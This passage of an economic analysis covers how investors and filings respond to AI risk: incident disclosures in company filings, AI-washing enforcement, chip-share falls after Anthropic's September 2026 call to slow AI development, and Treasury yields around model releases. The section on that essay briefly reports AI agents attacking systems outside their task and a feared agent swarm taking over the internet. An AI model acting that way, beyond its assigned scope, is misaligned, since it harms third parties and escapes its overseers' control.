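Companies had disclosed the relevant risk both before and after 845 of the incidents (44.5%). They disclosed it only afterwards for 99 and never for 950. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power.

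The most likely reason is that some incidents cost the company money while others mainly harm other people. A faulty product leads to recalls, lawsuits and lost customers. Disinformation harms the public but rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. Discrimination and privacy violations fall in between, since the victims can complain or sue, and filings covered fewer than half of those incidents. Fraud also fits this explanation, as companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system at other people's expense.

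Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that some companies concealed risks that mattered financially. They did test whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, 29% of social system harms matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the actual data.

Disclosure has grown quickly since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But for social system harms, the share was still 96% over the period since 2024.

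Filings changed little after an incident. When a company had disclosed the risk beforehand and continued to do so, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and changed it without adding anything about the risk in another 44%. It added information about the risk in 8%. It named the technology, product or harm involved in only 2.7%, and reported the incident itself in 1.2%. When a company had not disclosed the risk beforehand, it added the risk afterwards in only 9% of cases.

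An investor who reads these filings therefore learns which AI problems a company considers expensive, but little about how often they occur. Even that information may become less useful as more companies give the same warnings. In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500 index named AI as a material risk, and by 2025, 72% did. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies that warned of attacks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to give warnings regardless of their exposure.

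Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about a company's AI as a whole, so true coverage is probably lower than these figures. The incidents come from news reports, and five large companies account for 76% of those matched. The sample leaves out private developers, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It also leaves out the risk disclosures Anthropic made for its 2026 stock market listing.

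### Human-centred AI and share volatility

In *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies benefit financially from designing AI responsibly. They used a language model to search 2.87 million patents of Chinese listed companies for AI inventions that put people first, for example through ethical safeguards or by assisting workers instead of replacing them. They then compared the number of these patents with firm-specific volatility, which is how much a company's monthly share returns varied in a year after removing movements explained by three market-wide factors. The data cover 16,461 company-years from 2015 to 2023.

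Companies with more human-centred patents had slightly steadier shares. The estimated coefficient is −0.0024 on the logarithm of one plus the number of patents. A company's first such patent therefore goes with a fall in volatility of 0.0024 × ln 2, or about 0.0017. Since average volatility was 0.085, this is a change from 8.5% a month to about 8.3%. (The article's text gives a coefficient ten times larger, but the results table and further tests support the smaller one.)

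Liu and colleagues found that human-centred AI is associated with lower risk, but their design does not establish their claim that it "reduces" risk. They control for industry, year and company traits such as size and debt, but do not compare the same company before and after it changes its approach. The companies with human-centred patents typically had about seven times the assets of the others, and may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

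A further test matched companies with these patents one-to-one to similar companies without them, but it does little to settle the matter. It can account only for measured traits, and the reported sample size is hard to explain. The average number of patents implies that at most about 750 company-years included one, so the matched sample should hold no more than 1,500, but the results table lists 12,370.

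Even a causal effect would be weak evidence about safety frameworks, because patents describe inventions rather than promises about dangerous capabilities. Steadier share prices would not necessarily lower a company's cost of capital, since firm-specific volatility matters little to investors who hold many different shares.

### Whether claiming AI attracts money

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in 40% of them, according to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019). Tech Edition reports that MMC also found start-ups with the AI label could attract 15–50% more funding than other software companies. The label may not have caused the difference, since real AI companies could have had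 better staff or larger markets. Not every misclassified start-up had lied, since third parties had sometimes applied the label and the start-ups had little reason to correct them.

More recent results in Sudarmaji's *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (2026) challenge the idea that AI start-ups attract more funding because of the label. The number of employees was the strongest predictor of funding. Sudarmaji suggests that the label is a weaker signal now that AI is becoming ordinary infrastructure. This would be consistent with MMC's earlier finding if so many start-ups now claim to use AI that the claim no longer distinguishes them.

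*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares what about 2,300 listed Chinese companies disclosed about AI with what they invested in it. Companies combined strong claims with low investment in 12.4% of the quarterly observations. A similar US study put the figure at about 10.8%. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made the problem worse, because a company can now produce a sophisticated technical description at almost no cost, whatever its abilities. In Spence's terms, describing the technology has become equally cheap for capable and incapable companies.

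Such claims seem to bring in some money. Liu and Li found in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) that Chinese companies whose AI disclosures were mostly symbolic obtained bank loans more easily. US companies about to sell new shares have sharply increased their talk of AI on earnings calls without hiring more people to develop it. Share prices responded about seven times as strongly to this talk as to AI talk at other times, though the planned share sale could itself have affected prices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Price reactions to real model releases are not comparable, because investors can try the product.

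### Enforcement and investor lawsuits

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Nisli calls the AI label "a pricing mechanism" and argues that founders who fabricate it go beyond optimism and commit securities fraud. US authorities have taken action over such claims. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI, and they paid $400,000 between them. In January 2025 it settled, without a penalty, with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, when people were still helping with most orders.

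The criminal cases involve larger sums. Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million, according to *VC-backed startups commit more fraud* by whatastartup. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2025, alleging that workers in the Philippines manually completed purchases that he had attributed to AI. In 2024, prosecutors had charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with fraud. The SEC sued both founders. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, took action in 2024 against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer.

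None of these cases concerned a safety framework. The authorities could check a specific claim about a product against what the product did, but a company's claim that its safeguards are adequate is much harder to check.

Investors also sue companies, usually as a group after a share price falls. They filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 16. Investors filed 12 of those 2025 cases in the first half of the year and only 4 in the second, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, so commentators' projections of about 30 for 2026 may be unreliable.

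InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that the AI cases made up 13% of core securities class action filings in the first half of 2026 but nearly three-quarters of alleged investor losses. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), attributes such imbalances to a small number of very large cases. The counts do not measure AI washing, because they include disputes over data centres and hardware (CFO Dive, 2026) and because a lawsuit is only an allegation.

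### When a safety statement misleads investors

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids companies to make false statements about material facts. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they omit. Silence alone does not break the rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A developer that says nothing about its safety tests may therefore be within the rule even if one failed, while a developer that publicises its successful tests and omits the failure may not be. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money as a result.

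Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a company can also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet on this basis. Alphabet had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had discovered a privacy flaw in its social network Google+.

Courts dismiss claims over vague promotion, known as puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court rejected a lawsuit over a health insurer's general assurances that it had policies for complying with the law. By contrast, after an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 people, a judge in 2012 allowed investors to sue the coal company over its safety statements, which included specific injury rates.

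By this standard, a court would probably treat "we are committed to safe AI" as puffery, but it could check whether "outside experts tested this model before release" is true. "We believe our safeguards are sufficient" is an opinion, but it can still mislead if the company does not believe it or omits important facts about how it reached that view. The Supreme Court set out this approach to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares to the public.

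These rules give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". A company that breaks a specific promise risks being sued, so investors have more reason to believe such a promise. The discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues marked down reduces the legal risk but gives investors less information.

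## Share prices after safety announcements

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole AI industry to slow down. Chip shares fell sharply when US markets opened on Monday. The episode suits an event study better than most safety news does, because the date is clear, the exchanges were closed when the news came out, and many listed companies stood to gain or lose.

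In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which has made progress much faster. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call for a slowdown the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also agreed.

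In the essay, Anthropic unilaterally commits to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He writes that pacing progress does not mean halting training. The access commitment mainly concerns investors in Anthropic, while the wider proposal could affect anyone who sells chips, power or buildings to AI companies.

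### The fall in chip shares

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, closed 5.86% lower on Monday, as 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*. All 30 shares fell, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), which also cites an estimate that chip supply chain companies lost more than $500 billion in value. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 0.48%, and Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that more of its shares rose than fell.

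The table gives estimated abnormal returns for some of these shares, assuming that each would otherwise have moved only with the S&P 500. It shows results for a beta of 1, meaning that a share usually moves as much as the market, and for a beta of 2.

| Share or index | Change at close | Abnormal return, beta 1 | Abnormal return, beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | −5.4% | −4.9% |
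| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −3.9% | −3.4% |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | −4.3% | −3.8% |
| Intel | −5.6% | −5.1% | −4.6% |
| Marvell | −7.3% | −6.8% | −6.4% |
| SpaceX | −2.0% | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Adobe | +5.3% | +5.8% | +6.3% |
| CrowdStrike | +13.9% | +14.3% | +14.8% |

The choice of beta makes little difference because the market barely moved. The estimates for chipmakers are probably slightly too small, since Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other share did.

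A fall of this size was unusual but not extraordinary for chip shares in 2026. It was the index's largest since 1 July, and the index fell by 6.4% on 4 December, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. At least three of the roughly 110 trading days from 1 July to 4 December therefore brought a fall of 5.86% or more. If the essay had no effect, the chance that one of these falls would come on the first trading day after it was about 3%, or higher if there were other such falls in the autumn. Even this comparison slightly overstates the evidence, since people single out this essay partly because prices fell after it.

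### Other news that day

Investors had several other reasons to sell. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, lists an oil price above $108 a barrel, a 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds, and growing expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Higher interest rates raise the return investors require from shares, which reduces what they will pay for profits far in the future. 金融界 also cites bad earnings news from Bank of America.

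Most of these pressures changed little over the day. Oil closed only 1% higher, at $105.68, and the bond yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98%. Traders put the probability of a rate rise at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), but a high US inflation figure had already come out on Friday, so Friday's prices should already have reflected that expectation.

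Chip shares also began to fall before the bond and oil markets reopened. 证券时报's *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走？* (2026) reported that at 10:15 on Sunday morning in New York, Nvidia was already down 2.16%, AMD 3.22% and Intel 3.81% in off-exchange trading. These falls were 64% to 73% as large as those at Monday's close. Few people trade at such hours and prices can be unreliable, but these traders can't have been reacting to Monday's rise in bond yields or to Bank of America.

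The pattern across industries also points to the slowdown call rather than interest rates. Worries about rates would normally hurt both software companies and chipmakers, because investors value them largely for their future growth. Instead, a fund that holds software and cybersecurity shares beat a chip fund by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record between the two, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited in *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑* (정, 2026). On the Tuesday, when investors were again worried about the coming rate decision, all the main indexes fell, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.84%, more than on Monday (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat*, 2026).

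News of a delay to OpenAI's stock market listing is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. In an interview published on the same Saturday, Altman said OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. A developer that raises less money can buy fewer chips, so this news could have lowered the same companies' share prices. It could also explain much of the 10.7% fall in shares of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI. Choe points out that a later listing would delay a large inflow of cash to OpenAI's early investors.

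### Why some AI companies gained

By mid-morning on Monday, Alphabet had risen by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon had fallen by about 1.6%. Alphabet's and Meta's gains probably lasted, because the S&P 500 sector that includes both closed 2.79% higher.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that slower progress would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The hyperscalers have to keep building data centres to meet demand while models improve quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they already have.

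Suppose a cloud company takes in 100 from its operations and spends 80 of it on data centres, which leaves 20 for shareholders. If a slowdown reduces its takings to 95 but lets it cut that spending to 50, shareholders are left with 45, while its suppliers lose 30. The company gains from the slowdown only if it saves more on construction than it loses in future sales.

Amazon does not fit Luria's explanation well. It spends heavily on data centres, so its shares should have risen with the others. Its investment in Anthropic does not readily explain the difference, because Google has also invested in Anthropic and Alphabet's shares rose. Four shares over one morning are too few to confirm an explanation, and Luria was interpreting moves that had already happened.

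Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending would fall at all. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down. The Chinese developer Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Meta's rise fits both Ives's reading and Luria's, but the fall in chip shares fits only Luria's, since companies that are catching up would still need chips.

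Other analysts thought a slowdown would delay spending rather than cancel it. Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X told reporters that an agreement among three chief executives would not change investment in chips and power, and that slower releases could help companies earn money from what they had already built. The research firm Bernstein argued that slower development did not mean less investment in computing.

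Even a small doubt about spending can matter if share prices already assume that everything will go well. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS did not expect a large slowdown, because the leading developers had recently announced major investments in infrastructure. He still called the debate a significant new risk for the chip industry, because companies could meet investors' expectations only if data centre construction went very well (APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026)).

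Software and cybersecurity shares probably rose for different reasons. Software companies such as Adobe had lost value earlier because investors feared that AI products would replace the companies' own, so a slowdown would give them more time. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks may have gained because Amodei had warned of very damaging cyberattacks. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if model development slowed. The record gap between software and chip shares therefore reflects at least two effects, only one of which concerns the speed of AI progress.

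### How likely investors thought a slowdown was

A fall in share prices reflects both how bad an event would be and how likely investors think it is. If a slowdown would cut the value of chip companies by a fraction L, then an abnormal return AR implies a change in its probability of

Δp = −AR / L

With a beta of 2, the chip index's estimated abnormal return in the table is −4.9%. If a real slowdown would cut chip companies' value by 40%, investors raised its probability by 4.9/40, or about 12 percentage points. If it would cut their value by only 20%, the increase was about 25 points. Both figures assume that the call for a slowdown caused the whole abnormal return. If Altman's remarks about a listing also contributed, the true increase was smaller.

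Investors had good reasons to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown on Monday (罗, 2026, *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*), although the Speaker of the House of Representatives supported guardrails for the industry. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training and said that until they did, they were "not actually slowing down."

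The chip index soon recovered. Judging from the reported fall of 692.72 points, it dropped from about 11,820 before the essay to about 11,130 on 14 September. On 23 September it was trading at 12,433, down 2.02% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026). That implies a close near 12,690 the day before, about 7% higher than before the essay.

A study of only the first day would find a large loss, but a study of the seven trading days to 22 September would find a gain, at least before adjusting for the market. Investors may have decided that the laboratories would not slow down after all. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models by 23 September. But longer windows include more unrelated news, so the recovery does not prove that the first reaction was a mistake.

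Later movements show that little can be concluded from a few weeks of chip prices. The index reached 13,217.82 on 6 October, then fell on each of the next eight trading days, losing 15.7% in total (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026). It closed at 11,137.29 on 16 October, almost exactly its level after the slowdown call.

Amodei published a second essay on pacing before 3 December. It proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems' self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Chip shares fell by 6.4% on 4 December, but the essay probably wasn't the cause. It was already public the day before, when the index rose above 10,000. In September, by contrast, traders had marked chip shares down within about a day. Investors may have learned little from the second essay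 because they already knew Amodei's position.

### News about one company's care

The September fall shows that investors react when influential people suggest that the industry may buy less computing power, but not that they punish or reward a developer for being careful. A company that adds safeguards while its rivals do not may lose sales to them, but the industry still buys about as many chips as before. If all developers slow down together, none loses sales to a rival, but their suppliers may sell less.

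Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators concerned only Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time. Its backers' shares are a poor measure of how investors reacted. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a backer worth $3 trillion owned 10% of Anthropic, the stake would make up about 3.2% of the backer's value, so a 5% change in Anthropic's value would move the backer's shares by only 0.16%. Alphabet and Amazon shares both moved far more than that on Monday, in opposite directions.

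SpaceX is a slightly more direct comparison because it was listed and its chief executive had endorsed the slowdown. Its shares fell 2%, while Alphabet and Meta, which also develop advanced models, rose. This could mean investors expected SpaceX to give up growth. However, SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, and its abnormal return on the estimates above was only −1.0% to −1.5%, which could easily be ordinary variation.

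Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its future models on the same Monday. According to 罗, it forbids the models from helping to make weapons, forming their own goals, hiding misconduct or tampering with records of their reasoning. The code sets rules for model behaviour rather than the thresholds for dangerous capabilities found in a safety framework, but both are promises by a listed company about how it will limit its AI.

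Microsoft's share price shows no clear response to the code. It rose 1.6% that morning, close to the average of about 1.7% for Alphabet and Meta. Adding Amazon lowers that average to 0.6%, one percentage point below Microsoft's gain, so the apparent effect of the code depends on whether Amazon belongs in the comparison. Microsoft also plans to use the code only for models it develops from 2027, and it may have published the document after these prices were recorded.

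### Why the effect of a framework is hard to detect

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the release of a safety framework by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. Such a study would have little chance of finding an effect of realistic size. The number of announcements it needs is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

A study of how safety announcements affect share prices needs about (2.8s/d)² announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Here s is the standard deviation of a share's abnormal return on an ordinary day, and d is the true average effect of an announcement. If s is 1.5% and a framework changes a company's value by 0.5%, the study needs about 71 announcements. If the effect is 0.1%, it needs more than 1,700.

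By the end of 2025, only five large US-listed companies, including Nvidia, had published a framework. With five announcements, a study could reliably detect an average effect on share prices only if it were about 1.9% or more, which is about $56 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. A company would have to gain or lose a great deal of business because of its framework for its value to change by that much, especially as most of these companies earn the bulk of their profits from other business.

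A study of share prices after companies publish safety frameworks could include later versions of each framework, but most revisions contain less news than the first version. Even the first versions were only partly a surprise, because investors had known since the Seoul summit in May 2024 that many companies would publish one. If the study found no effect, investors might ignore safety, they might care about it but have already known what the companies would publish, or there might be an effect worth several billion dollars that the study failed to detect.

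Researchers may learn more from unexpected events than from planned announcements, because a company can publish a framework on a day when it also has good news but cannot choose when one of its models causes harm. A serious failure could also show that earlier promises were empty, which would change investors' beliefs more than another promise would. But it is hard to separate the loss of trust from the direct cost of the failure. OpenAI had no listed shares at the time of the incident that worried Amodei. If it had, a fall in their price would have been good evidence that investors cared about safety itself, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

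## Market prices after capability announcements

AI developers release major models far more often than they publish safety frameworks, so researchers can average market reactions over dozens of dates instead of relying on one. They can also study assets other than AI company shares. If investors think AI will transform the whole economy, a new model should affect even government bond prices.

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the borrower repays. When the price rises, the yield falls. The yields on US government bonds, called Treasuries, affect every AI developer because investors use them as a baseline for the return they require on riskier investments.

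### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 of a percentage point) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%. The fall is also more than 20 times the effect on the cost of capital that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated for socially responsible investors avoiding shares. But lower Treasury yields reduce the cost of capital for all companies, regardless of how careful they are about safety.

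The economists measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and again with 15 days on each side. They began before the release because outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Yields typically started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

Other news moves bond yields every day, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 random sets of dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and counted how often these produced an equally extreme change. This gives a p-value, the probability of such a result if releases had nothing to do with yields. After correcting for the many types of bond they tested, they got a p-value of 0.039 for the shorter window and 0.13 for the longer one. A cautious correction for trying two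 windows would double the smaller figure to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A test using random dates does not account for the possibility that one laboratory's release prompts another's. To allow for this, Andrews and Farboodi kept the real dates and shifted the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. They had to leave out the eight latest dates because too little later data existed, and the p-values rose to 0.08 and 0.15.

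The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when a single system will first pass a demanding set of tests of general intelligence, including robotics. The median forecast moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 for the shorter window.

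A clear result in only one of two groups does not prove that the groups differ, especially when both are small. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also compared the size of each change in the forecast with the change in yields. For 20-year Treasuries, the rank correlation was 0.59 over the shorter window, meaning that yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved closer by a larger amount. Over the longer window the correlation was 0.17, which could easily occur by chance.

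### How much depends on the dates

Companies announce, preview and release a model in stages, so researchers have to decide which date to use. Andrews and Farboodi changed some of their dates between versions of their study. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, but they later used 15 May. They also replaced the December 2024 release of OpenAI's o1 with its September preview, and moved Google's Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to the end of January 2025. All these dates are defensible, but with 15 trading days on each side, the old and new windows for each of these models do not overlap.

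The releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, which had about 250 trading days. An average day that year fell within roughly two windows if each window covers 15 days on either side of a release, and nearly four if it covers 30. Andrews and Farboodi separate the effects with a regression that gives every release the same effect and adds the effects where windows overlap. Releases probably differ a good deal in their effects, and the economists call their solution imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

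GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could have moved bond yields for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out any single date made little difference to the results. Yields still fell around good-news releases with any two or three dates left out, although some of these results lost statistical significance. The fall also remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and news sentiment. At long maturities, it was unusual even compared with random selections of dates that often matter to bond investors, such as Federal Reserve meetings and Treasury auctions.

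These checks make a coincidence with one dramatic event unlikely, but they cannot rule out that laboratories tend to release models when yields are falling for some other reason.

### Why falling yields are a puzzle

In simple economic models, AI that greatly speeds up growth should raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. AI that might kill everyone should also raise rates, since savings are useless to the dead. A simplified version of the relationship is

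r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − u

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. δ is the yearly probability that savings become irrelevant, through either extinction or extreme abundance. u is the effect of uncertainty, which leads people to save as a precaution.

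Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1%, δ is zero and u is 0.5%. The interest rate is then 2.5%. If AI raises expected growth, g, to 2%, the rate rises to 4.5%. If AI instead creates a 1% yearly chance of extinction, δ, the rate rises to 3.5%. Either change should raise the rate, so an investor who saw only the rate could not tell whether growth or extinction risk had increased.

Since yields fell, this model implies that investors came to expect slower growth, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or became more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of greater uncertainty. In their model, uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should have lowered the interest rates implied for distant years more than for nearer ones. Instead, rates for all years from ten years ahead fell by similar amounts.

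That fall was about 0.098 of a percentage point per release. With γ at 2, it would mean that each release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 points. The total over 30 releases would be 1.47 points, which is hard to believe because it is most of the growth a rich country normally expects. If growth expectations did not change, the yearly probability investors gave to extinction or boundless abundance must have fallen by 2.93 points in total. It must therefore have started at least that high, which is also hard to believe.

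The prices of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries give some evidence that the probability of extreme outcomes was not the only thing that changed. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose at long maturities, though the change was only marginally significant. Investors may have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

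In the first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi took the simple model more literally. They used only releases from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. They concluded that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. The later split by Metaculus forecasts showed that yields fell most when AI seemed to be advancing faster, which made this reading less natural. It would require investors to think that faster progress in AI is bad for growth or makes extreme outcomes less likely.

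By July 2026, the economists gave more weight to models in which yields can fall even as investors become more optimistic. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose out. In Ricardo Caballero's, AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of their gains and so bid up the price of bonds. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for a third explanation, that AI-driven growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around releases.

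The first two explanations seem more plausible than a collapse in growth expectations, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them. It is also unclear why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been so disappointing. On a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

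### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones from late 2022 to 2025, adding models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

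In the 15 trading days either side of the release of a closed model, the yield on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend. Around the release of an open model, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. The statistical evidence is stronger for the fall and for the difference between the two effects than for the rise, which Björkegren could not distinguish from ordinary movements in some further tests. Across all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

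Björkegren found that whether a model was open or closed explained the movements in bond yields better than its performance score, its distance from the best model available or, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese. This is a serious problem for using yields to measure AI capability, because Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around open and closed releases, so both seemed to bring comparable news about progress. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts closer and those that pushed them back. However, the two studies used different lists of models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

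If the difference is real, investors may care about who will profit from a model. Many companies can build on an open model, and they might borrow to do so, which would push interest rates up. The profits from a closed model go mainly to its developer and the developer's backers. If they are wealthy and save most of what they gain, as in Caballero's economic model, rates would fall.

Another possible explanation is that investors see open models as more dangerous, since users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. In the formula above, that would raise δ and therefore the interest rate. Expecting open models to bring faster growth would also raise the interest rate. Bond yields are one of the few market prices that should reflect fear of an AI catastrophe, but optimism about growth would move them in the same direction.

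### Which shares gain

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 around model releases, or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use. A new model could still help some companies and harm others by similar amounts, leaving an index unchanged. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for such differences between companies in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*.

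Researchers used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of global use. They calculated weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026 by combining the number of users, their spending and the amount of text processed. They then estimated how strongly each US company's shares had moved with this growth over the previous 13 weeks, after removing the effect of the wider market. Each week they ranked about 3,400 companies by this "AI exposure" and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

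For 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies' shares beat the least exposed by a total of 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later, a difference significant at the 1% level. Adjusting for the usual effects of traits such as size, profitability and recent price gains reduces the difference to 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. The economists describe the response to 36 releases by other developers as more muted. When counted from five days before the release, the difference reaches about 3.5% for the leading developers and 2% for the rest.

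The grouping is based on who released a model rather than how good it was, so it cannot show that investors reward capability itself. A leading developer's model also reaches more customers and gets more attention. The two studies differ on which developers are at the frontier, since Andrews and Farboodi included xAI and left DeepSeek and Meta out of their main analysis.

The exposure measure also produces some unusual rankings. AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise, had the highest average exposure, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. The chipmaker AMD was among the most negative. Each estimate uses only 13 weeks of data, so some of these rankings are probably due to chance, but chance alone should not make the top fifth of companies outperform later.

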